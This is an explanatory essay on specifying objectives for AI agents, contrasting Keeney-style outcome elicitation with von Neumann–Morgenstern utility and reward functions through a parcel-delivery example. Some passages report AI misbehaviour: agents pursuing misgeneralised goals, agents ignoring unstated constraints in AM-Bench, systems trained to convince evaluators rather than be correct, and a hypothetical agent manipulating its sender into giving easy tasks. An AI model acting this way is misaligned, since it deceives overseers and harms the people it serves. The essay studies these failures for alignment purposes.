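# Specifying objectives for AI agents: eliciting outcomes compared with writing utility and reward functions

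## Actions, contexts, outcomes and the ways an objective can be wrong

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to achieve something on someone's behalf, such as booking a trip, steering a vehicle or editing a database. To choose sensibly, it needs an objective, which is a way to tell better results from worse. People supply objectives in two main ways. They can say which outcomes they want, and then somebody (or the agent itself) works out which actions produce those outcomes in which circumstances. Or a designer can write a function that scores results with numbers, and the agent looks for the actions with the highest score. Decision theorists call this a utility function. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, it is usually a reward function. A stated outcome, a utility function or a reward function can each fail to match what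 the person had in mind, and a more capable agent will then pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

A delivery example shows the parts of a decision problem. An agent has to send a fragile parcel across a city, by motorway or by the town road. The road surface is dry with probability 0.8 and icy with probability 0.2, and the agent must choose a route before it knows the road's condition.

| | Road dry (0.8) | Road icy (0.2) |
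|---|---|---|
| **Motorway** | 30 minutes, intact | 50 minutes, broken |
| **Town road** | 45 minutes, intact | 60 minutes, intact |

This is a consequence table. The rows are actions. The columns are contexts, the facts outside the agent's control that decide which outcome an action produces. Each cell holds an outcome: what is the case after the agent has acted, described by the features someone cares about. Here those are the minutes and the state of the parcel; the colour of the van does not matter to anyone. The philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the same layout for the question of whether to live on a boat that may or may not be seaworthy, and traces its standard use to Leonard Savage's decision theory of 1954. (Savage's own word for outcomes was "consequences", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*.)

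Suppose the sender tells the agent only to minimise minutes. The motorway takes 34 minutes on average (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50) and the town road 48, so the agent takes the motorway every time and breaks one parcel in five. The error is in the sender's objective, which leaves out the parcel's condition, and not in the agent's arithmetic or driving.

### Four forms of objective

An instruction or goal describes a state of affairs to reach. In the "Preference" section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a goal is a proposition of one of two sorts. An achievement goal has to be true in some final state (the parcel is at the address), while a maintenance goal has to be true in every state along the way (the parcel is never out in the rain). *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) uses the version from classical planning, where a goal is a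 set of facts and a plan is any sequence of actions that makes all of them true at the end. In the simplest version, the best plan is the shortest. A goal is either satisfied or not, so a parcel that arrives broken satisfies "the parcel is at the address" as well as one that arrives whole.

To elicit a list of outcomes, Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start with everything a person says about a task and ask why each item matters until they reach outcomes the person wants for their own sake. In their driving example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both turn out to be about time. They then look for a measurable quantity to stand in for each outcome, such as trip duration in seconds. The sender of the parcel might start with "use the motorway" and "keep off ice" and end up with two outcomes, arrival time and the parcel's condition. The list also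 needs trade-offs, because it identifies which outcomes matter but not how much delay the sender would accept to avoid a breakage.

A utility function assigns every outcome a number so that the preferred gamble always has the higher expected number. In the parcel example, most senders would rank the four outcomes the same way, from best to worst: intact in 30 minutes, intact in 45, intact in 60, and broken in 50. But the motorway could lead to the best or the worst outcome, and the town road to either of the two in between, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which road a sender would prefer. The textbook calls a bare ranking an ordinal preference, and calls a preference cardinal if the size of the differences matters, as it does in a utility function.

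A reward function assigns a number to each step or each finished task, and designers train or program the agent to maximise the expected sum, often with a discount on later rewards. For the parcel it might be minus one point per minute and minus 100 points for a breakage, which gives the motorway −54 on average and the town road −48. Rani and colleagues show that any correct goal can be converted into a correct reward function by giving the agent a positive reward for ending the task while the goal facts are true. The discount then makes the agent hurry. The reverse does not hold, because no goal about the final state can specify the long way round when a shortcut leads to the same state, whereas some reward function always permits the detour. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because the reward function in the proof is zero everywhere and therefore permits any behaviour.

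### Underspecification and overspecification

An objective that permits everything would hardly satisfy the person, and Rani and colleagues define terms that distinguish this defect from others. They start from a target behaviour, the particular sequence of states and actions the person has in mind. An objective is correct if the target is among the best solutions under it, and misspecified otherwise. It is underspecified if other behaviours would do just as well under it. It is overspecified if it singles out the target but a smaller objective would too, where size is the number of facts in a goal or of non-zero entries in a reward function.

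The definitions assume that every action leads to one result with certainty. We can apply them to a road that may be icy by treating the choice of route as the behaviour and the town road as the target.

| Objective given to the agent | Best route under it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise minutes | Motorway | Misspecified |
| Parcel reaches the address | Either | Underspecified |
| Parcel arrives intact, whatever the surface | Town road | Correct, nothing superfluous |
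| Parcel arrives intact, whatever the surface, and travels by the town road | Town road | Correct but overspecified |

An overspecified objective is still correct. Rani and colleagues warn that it may keep an AI system from finding creative solutions. By their own definition, this can happen only if the situation changes, because in a fixed situation the longer and shorter objectives pick out the same behaviour. For example, if a tram opened that took 20 minutes and never jolted its cargo, the last objective in the table would rule it out, but the third would allow it. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), which gives advice on writing test tasks for agents, uses the term more loosely for instructions that list the steps to follow, and recommends describing the end state instead.

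Underspecification is the more dangerous flaw, because the agent may pick the behaviour the person would have rejected. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) measured how often this happens with current language-model agents. It used 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory, each written in full and in six deficient versions that left the goal, the background information or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models were each run in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its information and operates its tools), for 20,160 runs in all. With the constraints missing, the agents finished the work about as often as with full instructions, in 77.5 per cent of runs against 77.0, but the share of runs that kept to the constraints fell from 98.7 per cent to 4.7, and no run both finished and complied. When the goal was missing, completion dropped to 13.8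 per cent, so the user would at least notice that something was wrong.

The test design partly explains the size of that fall. The test environments contain restricted tools that an agent can wrongly use, and the scoring penalises agents for breaking rules that nobody told them. But a sender who forgets to mention that the parcel is fragile puts the agent in much the same position, and can't rely on the agent to ask. Huang and colleagues estimate that if the agents had received full information whenever they requested some, compliance in the missing-constraint runs would have reached only 9.4 per cent.

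Which information is missing also matters. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that manage software infrastructure and found that vague wording about intent did limited harm when only one object could be meant. Agents acted on the wrong target or beyond the intended scope mainly because the instruction failed to identify the object to act on.

### Misspecification and goal misgeneralisation

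Rani and colleagues count an underspecified objective as correct, but most writing on AI safety uses a wider notion of misspecification. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes misspecification as the gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) names underspecification as a frequent cause of it. In this wider sense, a goal is misspecified if pursuing it as given leads to results the person did not want. "Deliver the parcel" is then misspecified if it leads the agent onto an icy motorway, even though the agent could also have satisfied it by taking the town road.

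*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes three ways in which a written reward can differ from the true one. Misweighting uses the right properties but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, cutting the breakage penalty from 100 points to 50 makes the motorway score higher, −44 against −48. The instruction to minimise minutes is the extreme case, since it sets the penalty to zero. Ontological misspecification uses a different property meant to represent the same thing, such as the reading from a jolt sensor in the box instead of the condition of the parcel. Scope misspecification measures the right property over too narrow a range, for instance by recording breakages only on dry days, when there are none.

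Stand-ins of this kind, called proxies, also mislead in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

An agent can also break the parcel when its objective is correct. Suppose the designers use the full reward function, with the 100-point penalty, and let the agent see the road surface before it leaves. They train it in a simulator where the road happens to be dry every day. The motorway is then always the best choice, so an agent that has learned only to arrive fast earns the same reward as one that has learned to arrive fast with the parcel intact. On the first icy day, the agent that learned only speed takes the motorway and risks breaking the parcel.

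*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as the case in which a learned system, despite correct feedback during training, behaves in a new situation as though it were optimising an unintended goal. The system must still be capable of the intended task in that situation, and its behaviour there must fit some other goal. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

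In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order while an expert bot demonstrated it. The agent was rewarded only for correct visits. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe the penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They count that as a capability failure, which is milder because an agent that does nothing usually scores about zero.

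The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent missed it and ran to the end anyway. The failure became rarer as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels.

We can tell misspecification from misgeneralisation by scoring the bad behaviour with the objective as written. On the icy day, if the objective counts only minutes, the motorway scores −50 and the town road −60. The objective is misspecified because the trip that breaks the parcel scores higher. With the breakage penalty included, the motorway scores −150 and the town road still scores −60. That objective ranks the routes correctly, so an agent that takes the motorway anyway has learned in training to pursue something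 else, which is misgeneralisation.

Better elicitation addresses only misspecification. Careful questions can reveal that the parcel is fragile and how long the sender would wait to keep it whole, but they don't affect which goal an agent learns when several goals earn the same reward in training. Bengio and colleagues point out that misgeneralisation can occur even when the goal is perfectly specified, and that both failures can occur together. The boundary between them depends on what counts as the specification. Kenton and colleagues include the training environment, so by their definition a simulator without ice is a specification mistake too. A consequence table with a column for ice might even help the designers notice the mistake, but they would still have to fix the training, and a better statement of what the sender wants would not do that.

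Training the agent in situations where the rival goals call for different actions, such as icy days in the parcel example, can fix the problem only if the reward is correct in those situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) assumes that it is, though it notes that real reward functions may be misspecified in such corner cases. If the designers had left out the penalty for breakage, training on any number of simulated icy days would only have taught the agent to take the motorway.

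## Formal utility functions and what they require

A utility function settles the choice of road, which a ranking of the parcel outcomes alone did not. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that such a function exists if and only if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, or axioms.

### Four axioms and a theorem

A gamble, or lottery, is a list of outcomes with probabilities that sum to one. Write A ≼ B if the person finds B at least as good as A, and A ~ B if the person finds them equally good. Write {pA, (1−p)C} for the gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The letters can stand for outcomes or for further gambles. The axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets them out, are these:

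| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can compare any two gambles | A ≼ B or B ≼ A |
| Transitivity | If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A | If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a worse and a better gamble is exactly as good as one that lies between them | If A ≼ B ≼ C, then {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B for some p |
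| Independence | Mixing the same third gamble into both sides, in the same proportion, does not reverse a preference | If A ≼ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C} for any C and p |

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, with a number for each outcome, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. Expected u is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability. Anyone who denies that such a function exists therefore has to reject an axiom. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, so any other function that fits the same preferences equals a·u + b, where a is positive. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, verified the existence and uniqueness of u with Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

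The proof constructs the utility function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between these two, and its utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a complicated gamble with its matching gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Every gamble thus reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst, and the person prefers the gamble with the higher chance.

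The reward function from the parcel example, with minus one point per minute and minus 100 for a breakage, gives the four outcomes −30, −45, −60 and −150. Adding 150 and dividing by 120 turns these into 1, 0.875, 0.75 and 0, which lead to the same choice between any two gambles. Because the scale is arbitrary, utilities cannot be compared across people. Two senders can both assign 0.9 to a 45-minute delivery although one cares far more about the parcel, so an agent that serves both needs a further assumption before it can add their scores.

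Continuity and independence both have well-known counterexamples. Continuity implies that a person would accept a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, in exchange for a modest gain. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for $10, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 note. Continuity also prevents an agent's utility function from expressing an absolute ban on breaking parcels. Some theories drop the axiom and let one consideration take priority over all others. But nearly every action carries some chance of the forbidden result, so an agent under such a ban would compare routes by their risk of breakage alone. It would take a week over a delivery if that cut the risk by one in a million.

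The French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard case against independence in 1953. In one version, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the $2,500 gamble in the second. But the second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from each side, so no utility function over sums of money fits both answers. Some defenders of the axiom reply that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is a different outcome from winning nothing in the second choice, because it comes with regret. If the outcomes are described that way, the two answers are consistent.

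### Savage's acts

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the probabilities in a gamble are given, but a sender may have only an opinion about the chance of ice. Leonard Savage's theory starts without probabilities. It has a set of states of the world, which are the contexts of the consequence table, and a set of outcomes. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Taking the motorway is the act that assigns "30 minutes, intact" to a dry road and "50 minutes, broken" to an icy one, so each row of the consequence table is an act in Savage's sense. Formal decision theory therefore already includes the mapping from actions and contexts to outcomes that is used in the less formal approach of asking people what they want.

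Savage proved that if preferences between acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. The utilities are again unique except for scale and zero point. The value of an act f is U(f) = Σ u(f(s))·P(s), summed over the states s. Choices about prizes reveal beliefs. For example, a sender who would rather win a prize if the road is dry than win it if a coin lands heads must think a dry road is more likely than heads.

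The theory requires the description of each outcome to include everything that affects its value, so that the outcome is worth the same in every state. If the recipient waits outside, an hour's delay is worse on a freezing day, so "60 minutes, intact" has to become "60 minutes, intact, with the recipient standing in the cold". This creates a difficulty because the theorem also requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that leaves the recipient standing in the cold on a warm day. Nobody could perform such an act, and it is hard to see why anyone should have a preference about it.

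The states must also be independent of the acts. "Parcel breaks" and "parcel survives" can't be the states, because taking the motorway makes a breakage more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit, who can't use her lifespan as a state and has to use something like her body's propensity to react to smoke. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids both demands by weighting each result by its probability given the act. But under his theory, a person's preferences no longer determine a unique set of probabilities. This hardly matters to a designer who can get the probability of ice from a weather service.

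### Measuring utilities with gambles

The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also provides a way to measure utility, called the standard gamble. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. An interviewer sets the utility of Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, then offers a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two. If the person is indifferent when the lottery gives a 75% chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 0.75.

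For the parcel, the best outcome (30 minutes, intact) gets a utility of 1 and the worst (broken) gets 0. The sender then has to say what chance of the best outcome would make a gamble between those two as good as a guaranteed delivery in 45 minutes. Suppose the sender answers 0.9 for 45 minutes and 0.7 for 60 minutes. The table can now list utilities instead of outcomes. It can also have a third row for an agent that sees the road before it chooses, because an act is any assignment of outcomes to states.

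| | Road dry (0.8) | Road icy (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Motorway** | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| **Town road** | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| **Motorway if dry, town road if icy** | 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |

An agent that has to commit in advance should therefore take the town road. Looking first adds 0.08 to expected utility, which the sender would value as much as an extra 8-percentage-point chance of the best outcome instead of the worst. This is an example of I. J. Good's 1967 result that an agent that maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision.

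The sender's answers also imply that the first 15 minutes of delay reduce utility by 0.1 and the next 15 by 0.2. The earlier reward function can't reproduce this with a constant penalty per minute, and a list of desired outcomes would not reveal it. All this assumes that the sender can answer such questions consistently, which people often fail to do.

### Outcomes with several attributes

One gamble question per outcome is practical for four outcomes. If a delivery had five attributes with four levels each, there would be 1,024 possible outcomes and, after fixing the best and worst, 1,022 questions. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the standard work on how to build the overall function from smaller pieces. In its simplest version, the additive form, each attribute has its own utility function running from 0 to 1 and a weight, and the weights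 sum to one:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Five attributes would require 14 questions. Ten would fix the middle levels, two for each attribute, and four would fix the weights, since the fifth weight is whatever remains.

The additive form is correct only if preferences between gambles depend only on the chances for each attribute taken separately, a condition decision analysts call additive independence. To test it, an interviewer can offer the sender two coin tosses. One gives a fast, intact delivery on heads and a slow, broken one on tails. The other gives a fast, broken delivery on heads and a slow, intact one on tails. Both offer an even chance of a fast delivery and an even chance of an intact one, so under additive independence the sender must find them equally good.

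Most senders would not, because it makes no difference to them how quickly a broken parcel arrives. If fast means 30 minutes and slow means 60, then with the utilities from before, and 0 for any broken parcel, the first toss is worth 0.5 and the second only 0.35. Suppose a designer still uses the additive form, with a weight of 0.7 on condition and 0.3 on time. This gives the right score to both intact deliveries and to the slow broken one, but gives 0.3 to the fast broken one. An agent choosing between a fast route that breaks four parcels in ten and a slow route that breaks none will then take the fast one, because it scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 and the slow one scores 0.70. By the sender's own utilities, the fast route is worth only 0.60. Multiplying the two attributes, with condition counting as 1 or 0, would remove the error, but a designer who never asked about combinations would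 not know about it.

### The case for a formal objective

Because the objective is stated in numbers, other people can check it before the agent acts. Assigning 0.9 to a 45-minute delivery means the sender would accept any risk of breakage below 10 per cent to save 15 minutes. A sender who finds that alarming can raise the number. A reviewer can also work out how wrong an input would have to be to change the decision. With the other figures fixed, the motorway becomes the better choice if the 0.9 falls below 0.825 or the chance of ice falls below 12.5 per cent.

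Health services in several countries make trade-offs explicit in this way with the quality-adjusted life year. A year in good health counts as 1 and death as 0, and a condition that people judge worse than death can count as less than 0. People's answers to questions about gambles supply the values in between. The services then compare treatments by their cost per adjusted year. Critics object that sighted people give blindness a low value, which implies that a blind person's year is worth less. This is a serious criticism, and critics can make it because the values are explicit. Officials who avoid putting a price on safety still make the trade-off. When they decide how much to spend on earthquake-proofing schools without stating a price, they tend to undervalue the children's lives.

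Orthogonal, an AI alignment research organisation, has the more ambitious aim of writing a goal entirely in mathematics, with no human words for a system to interpret. There would then be a definite answer to whether a mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions if given that goal, and the answer would not depend on what an AI system understands by "intact" or "harm". Orthogonal argues that a goal which refers to concepts in an AI's own model of the world can fail when the AI learns more and its concepts change.

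However, a question can have a definite answer that nobody can find, and Orthogonal itself expects its plan to fail in most scenarios. Any machine that someone could build would also fall short of the oracle. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) cites a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute choices that satisfy the axioms in a practical amount of time. Real systems therefore have to approximate, and may behave differently from the perfect maximiser.

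### Existence without content

The theorem guarantees a utility function for anyone who satisfies the axioms, but places almost no limit on what that function contains. A sender who preferred broken parcels could satisfy all four axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even an "agent" that does nothing maximises some utility function, and that any sequence of actions can be explained by a function that assigns 1 only to that sequence. The reply to Allais has the same weakness. If defenders of the axioms may redescribe outcomes whenever choices look inconsistent, no choices could count as inconsistent.

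The usual reply is to restrict what can count as an outcome. Once the sender has agreed that only the minutes and the parcel's condition matter, the axioms and the sender's two answers, 0.9 and 0.7, determine which road to take for any probability of ice. Some decision theorists accept that the theory is not a test of rationality and treat it as a way of organising what a person believes and wants. A designer needs little more than that. In either case, the content of the utility function comes from the sender, so the formal approach depends on asking the sender good questions.

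A harder version of the objection is that a utility of 0.9 does not record why a 45-minute delivery is nearly as good as a 30-minute one. If the reason is that the recipient goes out at one o'clock, the number will be badly wrong for a parcel that leaves at half past twelve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without a person's reasons, a system is unlikely to extend that person's preferences to new situations in ways the person would endorse. One formal tool for this is Dietrich and List's framework, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which preferences depend explicitly on properties of the options and the context, such as departure time. An interviewer would still have to find out which properties to include.

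### Whether preferences have to be complete

The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He thought that real people violate it, as they do other axioms, but he also found it hard to accept as a standard for how people ought to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. Such a person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good, which they call a preferential gap. If the options were equally good, a small bonus on one side, say $100, would settle the choice, but it might not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 in which people had incomplete preferences.

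Defenders of the completeness axiom reply that "people, in the end, make choices", as *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, so someone can be forced to choose without having such a judgement. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this objection to the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. People who compare two answers generally have to pick one and cannot report that they are incomparable. A perfectly rational person can then look irrational, because their arbitrary picks are recorded as preferences.

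*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises the concern that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no way to decide between two actions. But incompleteness doesn't always prevent a choice. One common method represents the person's preferences with a set of utility functions and rejects an action only if another action does at least as well under every function and better under at least one. Suppose the sender can only say that the utility of a 45-minute delivery is between 0.8 and 0.95. The town road is then worth between 0.78 and 0.90 and the motorway 0.80, so the agent can reject neither. If the agent can see whether the road is icy, the range doesn't affect its choice, because for every value in it the motorway is better on a dry road and the town road is better on an icy one.

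When the gap does matter, somebody has to choose a further rule, and the rules can give odd results. A cautious rule that maximises the worst-case expected utility would pick the motorway here, 0.80 against 0.78, although one parcel in five breaks on that route. This happens only because the broken parcel's value is fixed as an end point of the scale, while all the uncertainty is about how bad a delay is. Asking the sender another question would be better than relying on that rule.

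Another argument for completeness is that people with gaps in their preferences can end up worse off by their own standards. Suppose a sender has a voucher for fast delivery plus a £1 refund and can't compare it with a voucher for carbon-neutral delivery. The sender can swap the first for the second without going against any preference. If the sender also can't compare carbon-neutral delivery with fast delivery without the refund, they can then swap again, which leaves them with their original voucher minus the £1. Johan Gustafsson gives the fullest version of this "money pump" argument, then uses completeness to argue for the other three axioms.

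Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find the argument unconvincing because of a reply by Elliott Thornley that Petersen later formalised. The sender can adopt a rule of never accepting anything worse than an option already turned down, and will then refuse the second swap. The dispute is about whether a rational choice may depend on offers that are no longer available. Gustafsson holds that only the options still available should count. A program can at least follow the rule, since it only needs a record of past offers. Many decision theorists accept a weaker requirement, that a person with gaps in their preferences could fill them in without breaking any of the other rules for rational preferences.

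Giving up completeness has a drawback, which Lederman illustrates with a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. The consumer can't compare the present holdings with a trade that gains four apples and loses two oranges, or with one that gains four oranges and loses two apples. A coin toss between the two trades yields one extra apple and one extra orange on average, which the consumer would definitely prefer to the present holdings. The usual theories of incomplete preference, which keep independence, therefore tend to imply that the consumer should take the toss, even though it will result in one of the two trades and the consumer prefers neither to the present holdings. Lederman takes this as a reason to look for a theory without independence, and proves that a consistent one exists. Someone who finds independence more obvious could equally take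 it as a reason to keep completeness.

The dispute has little practical effect on much of what people ask agents to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to weigh price against quality or time against comfort, so a single scale is reasonable. The parcel is a task of this kind. They are concerned about systems that work across many contexts. An agent that adds up its scores over all the instructions it receives has an incentive to obtain easy ones, and might persuade the sender to order only short trips on dry days. They propose agents that have complete preferences within any fixed sequence of instructions but lack preferences between different sequences, so that the agent doesn't prefer to receive some instructions over others. They admit that it is unclear how to build this into systems at scale.

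### Tying the numbers to the world

Even a complete and consistent utility function contains words such as "intact", which an agent has to connect to something it can compute. *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, a forum post, uses the example of a utility function that is 1 if you have coffee and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows how to define having coffee in terms of the positions of atoms. Telling the system after each attempt whether it succeeded amounts to training it rather than specifying the function in advance. Giving the instruction in English requires a system that already turns English into the right function and is motivated to maximise it, which is harder to specify than having coffee.

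The post makes an exception for goals about formal systems. "Win at Go" has an exact definition because the rules of the game define winning, and the same is true of inserting a record into a database. Some of an agent's tasks are like this, and for them a formal objective can mean exactly what it appears to mean. One commenter suggests indirect normativity, in which the formula describes a process for working out what people value instead of listing the valuable outcomes. Another agrees with the post's complaint and argues that most of the difficulty of alignment is in finding what in a system's model of the world corresponds to what people care about.

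*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* instead defines an outcome as the history of the agent's interactions with its environment. This makes the utility function easier to state exactly, since the agent has direct access to its own record. But the record shows a jolt sensor reading of zero whether the parcel had a smooth ride or the sensor came loose at the depot, so the utility function no longer represents the sender's wish for an intact parcel.

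Language models make the problem less pressing than the coffee example suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that by imitating human text, such models may come to approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. A designer could use a model to classify the parcel as intact or not from a photograph, and feed the result into the utility function. The arithmetic stays exact, but any proof about the agent's behaviour now concerns what the model labels "intact". The model might label a dented box with an undamaged vase inside either way, and only the sender can say which label is right.

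## Eliciting desired outcomes and linking actions to them

The numbers in a utility function come from somebody's preferences, so an interviewer first has to find out what those preferences are about. Ralph Keeney, the decision analyst who co-wrote the standard work on multi-attribute utility, set out a procedure for this in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992). He complained that people usually look at their options first and only then consider what would make one better than another. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he calls this order backward because options matter only as ways of getting what one wants.

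### From a wish list to a consequence table

The interviewer first asks the person to list everything they hope to achieve, in whatever form it comes to mind, and then asks questions that lengthen the list. Keeney, in *Improving Your Decision-Making*, suggests asking what a perfect and a terrible option would look like, what the person might regret afterwards, and why they have set any limits. If several people have a stake in the decision, each lists objectives separately, so that the first speaker doesn't anchor the others. The sender of the parcel might begin with "be quick", "use the motorway" and "keep off ice". When asked to imagine a terrible delivery, the sender describes the recipient opening a box of broken porcelain, which reveals for the first time that the parcel is fragile.

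The interviewer then asks why each item matters. An item that matters because it leads to something else is a means objective, and the interviewer repeats the question about whatever it leads to. An item that matters for its own sake is a fundamental objective. The sender wants the motorway because it is quick, and wants speed because the recipient has to stay at home until the van comes. The sender worries about ice because a skid could break the porcelain. The fundamental objectives are therefore a short wait and an intact parcel.

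The answers also give the reason someone values an outcome, which a utility of 0.9 for a 45-minute delivery leaves out. If the reason is that the recipient goes out at one o'clock, the right measure is whether the van arrives before then.

Repeatedly asking why an objective matters can turn any objective into "a good life", so the interviewer needs a place to stop. Keeney uses two tests: the options under consideration must affect the objective, and the decision must include all the tools the person has for influencing it. Quality of life fails the second test when the question is what to have for dinner, because most ways of improving it have nothing to do with dinner. The United States Environmental Protection Agency could aim to reduce carbon monoxide emissions, concentrations in the air, people's exposure or the resulting illness, and each broader aim brings in more possible measures.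 The stopping point therefore also affects how much power an AI agent needs. A delivery agent needs only a van to deliver a parcel quickly and intact, but if it has to keep the recipient happy, it could also use the sender's bank card and phone to offer refunds and apologies.

Sorting objectives into means and fundamental objectives can produce surprises. Keeney lists 23 objectives for someone with cancer, and "get all the cancer" is only a means, like having the best physicians. The nine fundamental objectives include a lower chance of death in the near future and less pain. An agent that pursued the removal of cancer for its own sake might recommend an operation that the patient was unlikely to survive. The sorting also takes judgement. Keeney counts both "limit time in hospital" and "minimize inconvenience to self" as fundamental, although inconvenience is much of what makes a week in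 hospital bad. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues (2019), in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies in multi-criteria decision analysis*, note that analysts lack a systematic method for building such hierarchies.

Overlapping objectives can lead an agent to choose the worse option. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, warns against scoring a pipeline on operating accidents as well as on the deaths and environmental damage they cause, because this counts the same harm twice. Suppose a designer uses the earlier reward function, which subtracts one point per minute and 100 points for a breakage, and also subtracts 20 points for driving at motorway speed because speed makes breakages more likely. On a dry road, where no breakage could happen, the 30-minute motorway route scores −50 and the 45-minute town route scores −45. The agent therefore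 takes the town route, and the recipient waits 15 minutes longer.

Each fundamental objective then needs a measure. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting attributes to measure the achievement of objectives*, say measures should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Minutes of waiting do well on all five, but a jolt sensor measures a parcel's condition only indirectly. A measure can also contain a value judgement. If officials count deaths, preventing a ten-year-old's death is worth the same as preventing an eighty-year-old's. If they count expected years of life lost, preventing the child's death is worth eleven times as much (66 years against 6 in *Value-Focused Thinking*). Similarly, a courier who counts broken parcels treats a mug as mattering as much as an heirloom.

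Sometimes people have to work back from measures to the objectives those measures affect. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* deals with decisions in which someone receives a list of measures and has no opportunity to think about objectives. A designer who starts with whatever a delivery system already logs is in the same position.

The last step is to fill in the consequence table. The sender doesn't need to know anything about roads, because the courier can supply the journey times and a weather service can supply the chance of ice. If the forecast changes or a new road opens, the agent can recalculate the best action without interviewing the sender again. The approach is attractive for AI agents mainly because it separates what the sender wants from the facts.

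Means objectives are still useful here because they suggest new actions. "Protect it from jolts" might lead the agent to consider spending ten minutes on extra padding. If the padding works, the motorway trip takes 40 minutes on a dry road and 60 on an icy one, with the parcel intact either way. The town road takes 45 minutes when dry and 60 when icy, so the agent can discard it without knowing how the sender weighs time against breakage.

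A designer can extend Keeney's procedure by having the sender mark the outcomes they find unacceptable. The sender would probably mark "50 minutes, broken". That mark still doesn't determine whether the agent should avoid the unpadded motorway whenever ice is possible or only when it is likely.

### The same questions in reward design

In August 2026, Shi and Knox adapted the first part of Keeney's procedure for people who design reward functions. In their driving examples, they start with what someone might say about a trip and work toward quantities that a computer can record.

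| What the person says | Fundamental objective | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimise time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Drive safely, drive smoothly | Minimise collisions, minimise passenger discomfort | Peak acceleration or jerk (how suddenly acceleration changes), passenger satisfaction |

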